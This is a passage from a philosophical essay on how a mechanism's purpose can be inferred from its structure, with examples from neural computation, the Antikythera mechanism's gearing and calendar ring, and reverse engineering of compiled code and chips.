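A reader asked Egan how a theorist could know which correlations mattered without already having some idea of what the system does. She replied that the theorist starts with an observable ability, such as catching prey, and looks for whatever in the environment correlates with using it successfully. Scientists do work this way, but it means that they assume a purpose from the start. We also assume a purpose when we call a result a mistake. In an Ames room, whose distorted shape misleads people about what is in it, the visual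 filter performs its usual calculation. We say the result is wrong because we already take the filter's job to be helping someone see the room as it is. An examiner who doesn't already know a mechanism's job therefore can't learn it from cognitive content in Egan's sense.

### Objections from realists

Realists about representation think that what a state represents is a fact about the organism and doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory interests. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurones represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer is up to us. Some answers are much worse than others, given how the mechanism works and where it operates. Orlandi also thinks the ear example begs the question. Egan assumes that the two filters' states are of the same kind, but they aren't if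 a state's kind depends on what it is for. Orlandi notes that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge.

The barometer is a good example, but it doesn't support the idea that structure reveals purpose. Egan sorts the filters by what they compute and Orlandi by what they are for, and on either scheme we have to look outside a filter to learn which of the senses it serves.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, discusses an experiment in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from cells in macaques' brains that respond to faces. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the hue of the skin. On their account, each cell multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results (a dot product). Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues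 that both kinds compute the same function, so the researchers could distinguish them only by their content.

This doesn't quite refute Egan. Suppose we describe a face by two numbers, 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with weights 2 and 0 gives 6, and a cell with weights 0 and 2 gives 2. The cells give different outputs for the same face, so we can distinguish them mathematically. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which researchers find by observing how the cell responds to faces. That is true, and we couldn't explain how the monkey recognises anyone without knowing that the first number measures shape. But Egan could include what the numbers measure in her ecological component.

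Heemskerk gives an examiner a more useful way to narrow down a state's content, by limiting it to what later parts of the system can recover from that state. The limit is needed because researchers can often extract more information from a group of neurones than the rest of the brain can. Chang and Tsao used about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces that monkeys had seen, but this doesn't prove that the monkeys' brains read those cells in the same way. Under Heemskerk's proposal, if a toad's brain can recover only the presence of little black dots from a state, that state represents dots, even though the dots are usually flies.

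An examiner could in principle test this on the toad, regardless of what anyone wanted to explain, so it leaves the theorist less freedom than Egan allows. But it gives us only the representation's content, not its target. A toad that snaps at a dark pellet has correctly represented a dot but gets no food. Whether its visual system has failed depends on whether the system is for finding food, and the toad's brain can't recover anything that distinguishes food from pellets.

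How an organism responds to a state may be a better clue to the state's purpose. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen considers a pattern in the visual system that a ball normally produces, though clever lighting on a flat surface could produce it too. People with this pattern in their visual system cup their hands to pick the object up and expect it to roll on a slope. Matthen argues that if these responses are innate, the perceivers themselves treat the pattern as a sign of a sphere, and this interpretation isn't something scientists add. In her reply, Egan (2014) agrees that cognitive contents do useful explanatory work but denies that they make a mechanism the mechanism it is.

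In Matthen's example, the examiner can look at the response. A cupped hand suits a ball but would be a strange way to reach for a flat picture, so the response fits the ball better even though the visual pattern fits both. This case is unusually clear; a frog's snap, for instance, would suit a fly and a pellet equally well.

Despite their different vocabulary, realists and pragmatists agree that correlations between neural activity and the outside world help determine content. Egan, a pragmatist, calls these correlations "objective determinants of content" in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, and says the two sides disagree about whether they determine content completely. An examiner can identify these correlations without taking a side in that disagreement.

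### The circuit that holds the eyes still

Bechtel and Shagrir's other main example is a circuit in the brainstem that helps to control where the eyes point. Its inputs carry signals for the velocity of the eyes, and its output is a signal for their position. To get from one to the other, the circuit integrates, which means that it adds up small movements over time:

$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t \dot{E}(s)\,ds$$

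Here $E$ is the horizontal position of the eyes and $\dot{E}$ is their velocity. Suppose the eyes start by looking straight ahead. A signal for 200 degrees per second to the right lasts for 0.05 seconds, followed by a signal for 100 degrees per second to the left that lasts for 0.04 seconds. The circuit adds 10 degrees and subtracts 4, and its output then stays at 6 degrees to the right until another signal arrives.

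Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, explains why scientists believe the brain contains such a circuit. People can hold their eyes still in any position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. The most likely explanation is that the brain stores a memory of where the eyes are pointing, and a second network uses this memory to adjust the tension of the eye muscles.

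A wiring diagram of the circuit would not make its purpose obvious. In Sebastian Seung's model, which Egan describes, every unit is connected to all the others, any unit can receive an input, and only the state of the whole network represents an eye position. An input moves the network from one stable state to another, and these states form a continuous line, with a point for each eye position. A patient investigator could work out from the diagram that the network keeps a running total. But a running total could also be used to calculate the distance a car has travelled from its speed, or the volume of water in a bath from the flow of the tap.

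If the investigator can also see what the circuit connects to, they will find that activity in its input fibres correlates with eye velocity and that its output reaches the neurones that drive the eye muscles. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that the circuit's output is the integral of its input, just as the distance the eye moves is the integral of its velocity. Because the relation inside the circuit mirrors the one outside it, integration is the right operation for the task, and a circuit that factorised its inputs wouldn't bring the eyes to the right place.

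This match is evidence that the circuit is there to keep track of the eyes' position. We should expect a circuit with that purpose to integrate, but we have no particular reason to expect integration if the circuit is there to do something else, such as warn the rest of the brain that the eyes are moving, since a warning that outlasted the movement would be a nuisance. The match is useful evidence only because the connections already show that the circuit has to do with eyes. Without them it would be worth little, because the distance that *anything* moves is the integral of its velocity, so the circuit matches a car as well as it matches an eye.

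Knowing the surroundings also gives the investigator a standard for judging the circuit. Suppose its output slowly falls to zero when no signals arrive, so the eyes drift back to the centre. Considered alone, the circuit computes a fading total perfectly, just as the adder with the stuck carry line computed exclusive-or perfectly. But its output is wrong as a record of where the input signals should have left the eyes. Calling this a fault still assumes that the eyes are supposed to stay where they were, and an animal might benefit from having its gaze return to the centre.

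The scientists who identified the circuit's function did not have to infer its purpose in this way, because they already knew what its signals represented. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, recordings had shown that the system turned velocity signals into position signals, and theorists quickly concluded from the relation between velocity and position that it must be integrating. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic in thinking that the relevant facts about the environment are always apparent.

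### One setting, several purposes

Even a complete description of the surroundings may leave several purposes open. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a hypothesis that the same eye-position circuit serves three kinds of eye movement, which compensate for turns of the head, jump to a new point, or follow a moving object. We could say that the circuit has three purposes, or that it has one, which is to supply the eyes' position to whatever uses it. The choice hardly matters, because an output that is correct for one kind of movement is correct for the others.

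Whether Orlandi's barometer is right can depend on its purpose. Suppose a hill walker carries one. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about one hectopascal (the unit on weather maps) for every eight metres of ascent, so a fall of 12 hectopascals suggests a climb of roughly 100 metres. But pressure also falls when bad weather approaches. If the reading drops by 12 hectopascals while the walker rests in a hut, the barometer is right if its purpose is to warn of storms, but wrong by about 100 metres if its purpose is to measure height. The coin detector that went to Panama changed its purpose when it changed countries, but here the instrument, the hut and the mountain are the same whichever purpose the barometer has. A walker might want it for both jobs on the same afternoon.

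The setting can also mislead an examiner if it has changed since the mechanism was formed. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually the sea, but on a built-up coast it may be a row of street lamps. Someone who studied the hatchlings only on the built-up coast would see them reliably crawl towards the lamps, and might conclude that the mechanism was for reaching roads. The hatchlings die on the road, which is a reason to doubt this conclusion but doesn't show what the mechanism is for. To work that out, the examiner would have to know what the beach was like before it had street lamps.

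Some mechanisms create a different difficulty because they adjust to a new setting. Heemskerk points out that cells in the cortex can change their responses when the pattern of their inputs changes, so a piece of visual cortex moved to another system might begin to compute a different function. Egan's filter keeps its mathematical content when placed in an ear only if it doesn't adapt in this way. A mechanism's structure may therefore reflect its recent inputs if it adapts, or surroundings that no longer exist if it can't.

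## How is purpose inferred when the designer cannot be asked?

An archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar tool can't ask its maker what it was for, and may know nothing about the place where people used it. The usual method is to describe the parts, work out what they do, propose a task they would do well, use that proposal to predict something nobody has yet examined, and check the prediction.

Suppose the tool has two hinged arms. One ends in a small cup with a hole in the bottom, and the other in a blunt spike. Squeezing the arms together pushes the spike through whatever is in the cup and out through the hole. This would work well for removing the stones from cherries. If that was the purpose, the hole should be wider than a cherry stone and narrower than a cherry, and the hinge may hold traces of juice. The archaeologist can check both by measuring the hole and sending the hinge to a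 laboratory. If the hole is the right size but the hinge is clean, the tool might equally have been for olives.

Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* quotes Daniel Dennett's 1994 definition of reverse engineering as interpreting an artefact by analysing "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". The investigator asks, for example, why a sensible maker would have put a hole in a particular place and made it a particular size. This assumes that the maker wanted something and knew how to get it.

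Miłkowski notes that "reverse engineering" also refers to other activities. In 1990 the software engineers Chikofsky and Cross defined it as identifying a system's components and their relations, and describing the system in another form or more abstractly. Their definition doesn't mention function, and Miłkowski thinks it is broad enough to cover almost any scientific study of a complex system. He is more interested in rebuilding a system in a new form, because a copy that doesn't work shows that the description left something out.

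Barbara Webb and her collaborators built a robot that walks towards the song of male crickets, as female crickets do, using a physical copy of the cricket's ears. The insect has four eardrums joined by an air tube, which makes it much easier to tell where a sound comes from. Researchers using a purely computational model might have credited the cricket with far more processing than it needs. But Webb already knew that the female was looking for a mate. A working copy tests whether someone has understood the parts and what they do, but it may not show what the original was for, since a perfect copy of a cherry stoner would also work on olives.

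### When the maker was careless or used old parts

An investigator who assumes that a mechanism is well designed can infer the wrong purpose. For example, a padlock that opens with any key is a bad lock but a good latch, so someone who infers its purpose from the task it does best will conclude that it was meant to be a latch.

Reused parts cause a different mistake. Medieval builders often took blocks from ancient temples, and a block in a church wall may still have slots for the metal clamps that once held it to neighbouring blocks. An investigator who assumes that every slot serves the church will look for clamps that the church never had. Like the idle carry wiring in the stuck adder, the slots are evidence of an earlier purpose.

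Miłkowski notes that reverse engineering need only assume that a design was good enough, not that it was the best possible. Herbert Simon called settling for good enough "satisficing". This weaker assumption helps with the church, since a wall can be good enough and still contain useless slots, but not with the padlock, which isn't good enough as a lock.

A better remedy is to estimate how often makers get things wrong. Suppose the hole in the cherry stoner is too narrow for a cherry stone. If makers of cherry stoners never got the hole wrong, the narrow hole would refute the proposal. If one in ten did, it would only make the proposal ten times less likely relative to a rival purpose that requires a narrow hole. An archaeologist could estimate the failure rate for a common kitchen tool from other examples, but this is much harder for an object that is the only one of its kind.

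### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1900 and 1901, divers near the Greek island of Antikythera recovered the remains of a geared bronze device from a ship that sank in roughly 70 to 50 BC. The remains are now in 82 fragments. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a third of the original survives, including 30 gearwheels.

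The first investigators of the Antikythera mechanism relied heavily on the fact that it was found in a shipwreck. In 1902 they all agreed that it was part of the ship's equipment and had something to do with navigation, the historian Jones reports in *The Antikythera Mechanism and the Public Face of Greek Science*. Two of them took it for an astrolabe, an instrument for sighting the Sun and stars, because a few legible words seemed to refer to the Sun and Venus, but they couldn't explain the gears. A third thought it measured the distance a ship had sailed by counting the turns of a paddle wheel, which explained the gears but not the words. In 1905 the philologist Albert Rehm suggested that it was a planetarium, a moving model of the heavens, being shipped to a Roman buyer.

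Jones distinguishes between what the device did and what it was for. He thinks researchers have largely worked out what it did, but that its purpose remains an open question.

### Counting the Moon's circuits

The answer to the first question depends partly on counting teeth. When a wheel with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the second turns 64/38 times for each turn of the first. Wheels fixed to the same axle turn together, so the ratio for a whole train of gears is the product of the ratios for each pair. In the standard reconstruction, three pairs connect the wheel for the Sun to the gearing for the Moon:

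$$\frac{64}{38}\times\frac{48}{24}\times\frac{127}{32}=\frac{2\times 2\times 127}{38}=\frac{254}{19}\approx 13.37$$

Nineteen turns at one end of the train therefore give 254 at the other. Seen from the Earth, the Moon goes round the sky about once every 27.32 days, so 254 circuits take about 6,939.7 days, which is very close to the 6,939.6 or so days in 19 years. The train makes one wheel follow the Sun's yearly circuit and the other the Moon's monthly one. Jones says a ratio of 19 to 254 would be compelling evidence for this reading even if nobody had seen the outside of the device, because ancient astronomers knew the relation well.

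The number 127 is especially strong evidence that the wheel was meant to track the Moon. It is prime, so a craftsman can't mark out 127 teeth by dividing a circle into equal parts and then dividing each part again. A wheel with 128 teeth would be easier to make, since repeated halving is enough, but it would give 256/19 and send the Moon round two extra times in 19 years. Someone who chose 127 presumably wanted half of 254. This argument depends on counting the teeth on the metal itself. If damage left researchers unsure whether a wheel had 127 teeth or 128, and they chose 127 because it suited the Moon, the number couldn't serve as independent evidence of the wheel's purpose.

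The steps draw on different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The wheels have 64, 38, 48, 24, 127 and 32 teeth | The metal, with estimates where teeth are missing |
| Nineteen turns become 254 | Arithmetic |
| The turns match the circuits of the Sun and Moon | Astronomy |
| The front dial gives positions in the signs of the zodiac | The inscribed scale |
| An upper dial on the back counts the months of a 19-year cycle, using a calendar from Corinth | The dial and its inscriptions |

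The upper dial on the back, which covers a 19-year cycle of 235 months, agrees with the gear train. While the Sun goes round 19 times, the Moon goes round 254 times, so the Moon overtakes the Sun 254 − 19 = 235 times. Each overtaking is a new moon.

Derek de Solla Price, who published the first detailed study of the gears in 1974, had guessed that this dial might show a 19-year cycle, but said the gearing was too incomplete for him to be sure. He was more confident about the lower dial, whose pointer he thought went round once a month. Later work overturned this reading, and researchers now agree that the lower dial covers the 223 months of the Saros, a cycle after which eclipses repeat.

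The gear train also has a feature that would be hard to explain if the train did not represent the Moon's motion. The Moon speeds up and slows down during the month. A pin on one wheel sits in a slot on a second wheel, whose centre is slightly offset from the first's, so the second wheel does the same as it turns. This moves the Moon's pointer up to about 6.5 degrees ahead of or behind where a steady rate would put it, as in the theories of the Greek astronomer Hipparchus.

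Dennett argues that the proof that the Antikythera mechanism was a planetarium is that it would have made a good one. This is a strong argument about what the gears represent, since gears built for an unrelated task would be very unlikely to give the Moon's average speed, the variation in that speed and the cycle of its months. It doesn't explain why anyone wanted a model of the heavens.

### Parts that nobody has found

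Freeth and colleagues used the same method to reconstruct the missing gears for the planets. An inscription on the front cover gives the number 462 in its section on Venus and 442 in its section on Saturn. The researchers take 462 to be the number of years in which Venus repeats its motion relative to the Sun 289 times.

Ancient astronomers already knew two other figures for Venus. One was 5 repetitions in 8 years, which is simple but inaccurate. The other was 720 in 1,151 years, which is very accurate, but 1,151 is prime, so the gearing would need a wheel with 1,151 teeth. The figure on the inscription is almost as accurate and breaks into small factors:

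$$289=17\times 17 \qquad\qquad 462=2\times 3\times 7\times 11$$

A craftsman could build this ratio from wheels of ordinary size. Freeth and colleagues infer that the designer wanted accurate periods with small factors, and wheels shared between planets where possible. They look for periods that meet these conditions, and for Mercury they find 1,513 repetitions in 480 years. Since 1,513 is 17 × 89, it shares the factor 17 with the Venus period, and one fixed wheel of 51 teeth can serve both planets.

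The evidence for small factors is good, because two numbers in the inscription have them. The evidence for shared wheels is weaker. Freeth and colleagues point out that the surviving gear trains share wheels and that there is little room for the missing ones, but a maker who shares wheels in one part of a machine may not do so in another. The inscription's figures for the other planets are missing or illegible. A legible 480 in the section on Mercury would strongly support their proposal.

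Freeth and colleagues also add a pointer for the lunar nodes, the two places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. Eclipses happen only near the nodes, so such a pointer would connect the front of the device with the eclipse dial on the back. They acknowledge that there is no direct physical evidence for it. A good designer might have included one, but that is a poor reason to think this designer did.

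*Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) takes this reasoning further by inferring a lost dial from what the user would have needed. The Egyptian calendar has exactly 365 days, so it slips by a day against the seasons every four years. On this reconstruction, the user had to turn a calendar ring by one place every fourth year. The researchers built working models and found that they often forgot to turn the ring or couldn't remember whether they had. They conclude that a dial to remind the user was "mandatory". The experiment shows that a reminder would have been useful, but not that the mechanism had one, since many makers leave users to remember such things themselves.

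### Holes under the calendar ring

The calendar ring is a better test because part of it survives. It sits on the front of the device, above a row of small, closely spaced holes that probably let the user fix the ring in different positions. If there was one hole for each day of the year, the full circle had 365 holes for an Egyptian year, or 354 for a year of twelve lunar months alternating between 29 and 30 days.

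Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, estimated the number of holes in the full ring from X-ray measurements of 81 surviving holes, of which they used 79. They inferred the size of the circle from the curve of the surviving arc, then used the spacing of the holes to work out how many would fit round it. Their best estimate of the radius is 77.34 millimetres, which gives a circumference of about 486 millimetres, with a hole roughly every 1.37 millimetres.

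The ring has broken into sections that have shifted slightly, so Woan and Bayley let the position and rotation of each section vary and used Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability of each possible number of holes, given the measurements. They also treated errors along the circle separately from errors towards or away from its centre. The holes stray from their intended places by about 0.129 millimetres along the circle but only 0.028 millimetres in or out, as expected if the maker first scratched a circle and then punched holes along it. Without this distinction, the uncertainty in the count would have been about three times as large.

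Their estimate is 355.24 holes, with a 68 per cent probability that the true number lies between about 353.9 and 356.6, and a 99 per cent probability that it lies between 351.62 and 358.86. Holes beside a crack may have moved, so they repeated the analysis without these and without two short sections. The estimate fell to 354.08, with a 68 per cent range from about 352.7 to 355.6. If the holes were evenly spaced all the way round, the number must be whole, and the probabilities include these:

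| Number of holes | Using all the data | Without doubtful holes |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 8% | 21% |
| 354 | 19% | 27% |
| 355 | 28% | 23% |
| 356 | 25% | 12% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

Based on all the data, 354 holes is about 229 times more probable than 360. Woan and Bayley call 365 "not plausible", assuming, among other things, that the surviving sections lie flat in one plane and that researchers have found all the breaks.

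The metal alone doesn't establish that the ring had 354 holes, since 355 fits better when all the holes are included. We prefer 354 because a lunar year has 354 days and we know of no calendar that would need 355 holes. This is a reasonable use of outside knowledge, but it assumes that each hole stood for one day. A maker who only wanted to hold the ring firmly in many positions could have punched any convenient number.

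A lunar count is hard to reconcile with the usual view of the ring, in which Jones and others describe the scale above the holes as a 365-day Egyptian calendar. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2025), in *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts*, still divide their reconstructed ring into 365 days. They assign different numbers of days to the zodiac signs so that the dial shows the unequal lengths of the seasons. Their design reflects a real feature of the Sun's motion, but it doesn't explain the measurements of the holes.

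### Would the gears have turned?

The Antikythera mechanism would have been a poor planetarium if it jammed after a few months. Its gear teeth are triangular, whereas modern gears have curved teeth that keep the motion smooth. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) used a computer simulation to find out how much the tooth shape mattered.

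If the wheels had no other flaws, the pointers for the calendar and eclipse cycles never strayed by as much as a day, and the Moon's pointer typically strayed by about 0.6 degrees. That is small compared with the 6.5-degree variation that the pin and slot produce.

Szigety and Arenas then added the irregularities that Mike Edmunds had measured in X-ray scans of the fragments, such as unevenly spaced teeth. With these errors, 90 per cent of 30 simulated runs jammed. The eclipse train ran for 121 days on average and the Moon's train for 129. Because one crank drives every wheel, a jam anywhere stops the whole device.

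They conclude that either the mechanism never worked or its original errors were smaller than the ones Edmunds measured. They favour the second explanation, partly because it seems unlikely that anyone would build something so complicated that didn't run. This argument uses the assumption of good design to correct the measurements, so citing the corrected measurements as proof that the device was well made would be circular.

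But there are other reasons to distrust the measurements, and they don't depend on our opinion of the maker's skill. The bronze corroded during two thousand years under water, many wheels are incomplete, and the scans may not show exactly where each tooth begins and ends. The simulation is also uncertain, because Szigety and Arenas had to choose how far apart the wheels sat and how to divide some of the errors between the teeth and the axles.

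They also simulated a device with the largest errors that would still let it run. Its Moon pointer typically varied by 9.5 degrees, more than the variation the pin and slot were there to show. Edmunds had already found that errors would hide the variation in the Moon's speed, and concluded that the device was more for educational display than for accurate prediction. That is plausible, but the maker may have wanted accuracy and failed to achieve it, in which case the errors reflect the maker's skill rather than the device's purpose.

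### Teaching, display or astrology

Researchers broadly agree that the Antikythera Mechanism made calculations about the Sun, the Moon, calendars and eclipses, and agree less firmly that it also showed the planets. They disagree about who wanted this information. Price thought it might have been a computer for astrologers, but considered it more likely to be an exhibition piece, perhaps set in a statue. Michael Wright, who built a working reconstruction, lists philosophical study, teaching, entertainment, eclipse prediction and horoscopes as possible uses. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* asks in its subtitle whether the device was a planetarium or a calculator of lunar and solar time.

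To argue that the mechanism was made for teaching, Jones asks who would have had a use for every dial. An astrologer needed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, but not a dial on the back that follows a four-year cycle of athletic games. An astronomer could have used most of the displays, but would have wanted a direct way to set the year and date in the Egyptian calendar, the standard one for astronomical work, and the mechanism has none. Farmers and sailors watched the phases of the Moon and the rising of certain stars, but had little need for a device with thirty or more gears to do so. Jones says that a cheaper or more accurate method already existed for any single purpose. Astrologers, for instance, normally used written tables.

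In the first century BC, Geminos wrote an introduction to astronomy for non-specialists. It discusses the zodiac, the motions of the planets, the phases of the Moon, calendars and eclipses, and almost everything on the mechanism except the games has a counterpart in it. Jones concludes that the mechanism was also meant to explain astronomy to lay people. He suggests that its owner was someone like the philosopher Posidonius, who had a similar device according to Cicero. He adds that the owner may have been one of Posidonius's pupils in north-western Greece, where cities used the calendar on the back dial.

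The comparison with Geminos is good evidence, but the argument from unused dials is weaker than it seems because it depends on the maker having given the owner only what he needed. People who buy expensive machines often pay for functions they never use, and an astrologer might have wanted a dial for the games to impress his clients. Jones himself allows that a very prosperous astrologer might have bought a mechanism to impress clients.

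Some features may also be older than the machine. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* proposes 205 BC as the starting date for the device's cycles, more than a century before the shipwreck. Either the machine was already old when the ship sank, or a later workshop copied an earlier design and kept its starting date. In the second case, the games dial could also have been copied from a design made for an earlier customer.

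The inscriptions are probably the best clue to the intended user. Those on the back cover describe the front display, including the "little golden sphere" that stands for the Sun, and Freeth and colleagues call them a user manual. A professional astronomer wouldn't have needed to be told which sphere was the Sun, but an educated owner, a student or a dinner guest might have. The inscriptions therefore favour a lay audience, though they don't show whether the owner wanted to teach that audience or impress it.

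## Can purpose be recovered from code without names or documentation?

Names and comments help explain a program's purpose, roughly as the inscriptions did for the Antikythera mechanism, but most of them are lost before the program reaches anyone who might want to examine it. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues call names and comments a reader's two main sources of information about a program's subject matter. They add that understanding a function without comments depends almost entirely on the names.

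### From source code to machine code and back

A compiler drops comments because the processor doesn't use them. It also replaces named variables with registers or memory addresses, turns loops into comparisons and jumps, and may merge small functions into the functions that call them. A list of function names sometimes remains in the finished file, but many companies remove, or "strip", it before release.

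An analyst can reverse part of this. A disassembler turns the bytes back into single instructions, and a decompiler groups the instructions into loops, conditions and expressions in a language such as C. *Meaningful Variable Names for Decompiled Code* compares a fragment of C before compiling and after decompiling. Both versions fetch some data and print each byte as two hexadecimal digits, but the variables have new names:

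| Original name | Name after decompiling |
|---|---|
| asn | a1 |
| level | a2 |
| n | v13 |
| cp | v14 |
| buf | v15 |

The new names still carry some information. The decompiler identified two of the values as arguments, which the function's caller supplies, and marked them with an "a". It also preserved the order of the steps, the number 512 and the printing format. But the name "a2" doesn't show, as "level" did, that the value is a depth, presumably of indentation. The fragment keeps its function names, though a stripped program would lose most of those too. The usual exceptions are functions in shared system libraries, because they have to be looked up by name.

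Chips lose their names in a similar way. A designer describes a chip with named signals and modules, and software converts the description into gates and wires. To recover the gates, an analyst dissolves the packaging, removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each through a microscope. Software joins the photographs and aligns the layers so the analyst can follow a wire from one layer to the next. Most digital chips use a library of ready-made cells that look the same wherever they occur, so the analyst works out each kind only once. The result is a *netlist*, a list of the gates and the connections between them.

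The analyst then looks for larger units. Storage cells that share a clock and a write signal probably form a register. A row of stages that each pass a carry to the next is probably an adder, and the analyst can check this by comparing its outputs with those of a known adder. This comparison, like the one for the single gate, assumes a choice of which voltage is 1. If a register feeds an adder whose other input is fixed at 1, and the sum goes back into the register, the two form a counter. If the counter's value also selects a location in memory, and the data read from there determines which operation the chip performs next, then the counter tracks the chip's place in a program. The analyst can establish this from the netlist alone. If the counter's value goes only to the pins at the edge of the chip, the analyst learns that the chip counts something but can't tell whether it counts, for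 example, seconds or bottles.

### Reserving a seat

Software engineers met the same limit when they tried to automate the reading of old programs. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993), gave it a name. The *concept assignment problem* is to discover the human ideas that a program deals with and to match each idea to the code that carries it out. Their example is the difference between saying that a program "reserves an airline seat" and reciting this line:

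`if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat,customer)`

*Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, a 1994 article by Biggerstaff and colleagues, distinguishes programming concepts from human concepts. Programming concepts, such as sorting, searching and numerical integration, can be recognised by a tool that deduces them from the pattern of the algorithm. Human concepts include reserving a seat, or acquiring a target in a tank's fire-control program. Biggerstaff and colleagues argue that no algorithm can get from operations on numbers to human concepts with complete confidence, because nothing connects the two in advance. They call structural patterns necessary but not sufficient. A reader also has to guess from names, the way the programmer grouped the statements, the conventions of the trade and whatever the reader has already identified.

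Renaming everything in the airline example shows why they might think so:

`if (a = f(b)) && g(a) then h(a,c)`

This line could just as well lend a library book or assign a hospital bed. A reader can still tell that the program finds an item, checks it, and then does something involving it and a third party. As with the chess variable renamed X17, the reader recovers the item's role in the program but not what the item is.

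The longest example that Biggerstaff and colleagues discuss turns out differently. It comes from a debugger, a tool for finding faults in other programs. To set a breakpoint, a place where the other program will stop, the debugger saves the byte of code there and writes an interrupting byte over it. Once the program has stopped, the debugger puts the original byte back.

Biggerstaff and colleagues describe how a reader who knows all this would explore the code with DESIRE, their system for "design recovery". *Program Comprehension* (1995) explains design recovery as reverse engineering that also uses information from outside the source code. The reader notices two tables called `brkpts` and `brkat`, and guesses that they hold the saved bytes and their locations. He uses DESIRE to find the functions that use the tables, `set_brkpt` and `restore_brkpt`, and reads them to confirm the guess.

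He still hasn't found the routine that runs when a breakpoint interrupts the program. No other function calls it, because the hardware starts it. He therefore searches for functions that use the breakpoint data but lie outside the debugger's chain of calls, and finds `bpint3`. That search relies on structure and would work equally well if the names were meaningless. Structure can also mislead him. DESIRE can group all the functions reachable only through the debugger's main function, but that group omits `bpint3`, so he has to use his knowledge that it belongs there and add it by hand.

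Suppose someone deletes the comments from the debugger and gives everything in it a meaningless name. The reader still finds two tables of the same dimensions, one holding bytes and the other addresses. One function copies a byte from an address into the first table, copies the address into the second, and writes a fixed value over the byte. Another function puts the byte back. On an Intel processor the fixed value would be 204, the code for an instruction that Intel provides for setting breakpoints. A reader who knows this hardly needs the names. They might be unsure whether the program is a debugger or a tool that counts how often each line of a program runs, since both can use this technique, but what the program does after each interruption would probably show which it is.

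The debugger is easier to identify than the seat reservation because it has to work with something external that is publicly documented. Renaming variables doesn't change the value 204, and the breakpoints would stop working if that value were changed. The single line about seats contains no such value. A complete airline system would contain many, such as airport codes and the messages it prints on tickets, and these would also survive compiling.

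### Searching a list

Some parts of a program make sense to a reader who doesn't know what the program is for. Tenenberg's *Virtual machines and program comprehension* (1996) illustrates this with a function that searches a list. The function starts near the head of the list and compares each entry in turn with a given piece of text. If it finds a match, it records the position and returns "true". If it reaches the end, it returns "false".

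In Tenenberg's program, this function is part of a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly. The table is part of the representation of a graph, a set of points joined by links, and the program's top level visits the points by following the links. Tenenberg says that knowing about the graph is neither necessary nor helpful for working out how the search operates. He thinks that, in general, a reader needs to know about the application only at the highest level, and that each lower level has its own small subject, such as lists.

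His function contains helpful names, including `Find` and `List_Head`, but a reader could work out its purpose without them, because few things other than a search go through linked records comparing text until they find a match. It would be harder to work out why the search skips the first record. A comment explains that this record is a dummy, there only to mark the start of the list. Without the comment, the skip would look like a bug until the reader examined the function that adds entries and saw that it never stores anything in the first record.

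Names matter much more at the top level of a program. Another of Tenenberg's examples is the main routine of a noughts and crosses program, which consists almost entirely of calls to functions with names such as `Get_legal_move` and `test_for_win`. It is easy to follow even though he doesn't supply the code for any of these functions. Without the names, it would be a loop that alternates between two values until one of two tests succeeds.

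Tenenberg offers his view as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. He was responding to experiments which suggested that readers need to know a program's subject matter. One set used programs of 30 to 200 lines, which he thinks were too short to have more than one level. His explanation is plausible, but it depends on the program having distinct levels. He notes that he could have written the entire graph program as one routine of several thousand lines. A compiler that merges functions may do something similar to a carefully divided program.

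### Does a tool recognise purpose or remember it?

Biggerstaff and colleagues also built an experimental assistant, DM-TAO, that suggests concepts by itself. Someone first gives it a model of a subject that lists the concepts, the words programmers tend to use for them and the links between them. It then scans the code for clues, such as words, grammar and groupings. Each clue adds weight to the concepts connected with it, and when a concept's total passes a threshold, the assistant reports that the code contains that concept.

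Biggerstaff and colleagues tried DM-TAO on three files, about 600 lines in all, that defined the data for a windowing system. They listed by hand 27 concepts that a reader would need. DM-TAO found 20 of them, or 74 per cent, and made three false reports. This was respectable for an unfinished tool, but its model contained only 20 of the 27 concepts, so it seems to have found what someone had already built into its model. The files also kept their names and comments, so the result doesn't measure what anyone could recover from structure alone. The researchers called their experiments promising but not definitive.

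More recent tools learn from examples and don't need a hand-built model. The examples are easy to produce, since anyone can compile public source code, decompile it and compare the two versions. *Meaningful Variable Names for Decompiled Code* treats naming variables as machine translation from decompiled code. Large language models have also learned from a great deal of public code, and an analyst can ask one what an unlabelled function is for.

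If such a tool correctly restores the name "level" to a2, there are two possible explanations. It may have inferred the name from the code's structure, because the function passes a2 + 1 to something that runs before each line is printed, as indentation would. Or the same function may have been in its training data, since programmers copy public libraries into thousands of products. Either is fine for an analyst who just wants the right name, but only the first would show that the structure was evidence of the purpose. A test therefore needs a separate score for functions that have no close copy in the training data. It also needs a rule for which names count as correct, because requiring the original word would mark "depth" wrong even though it would serve a reader as well as "level".

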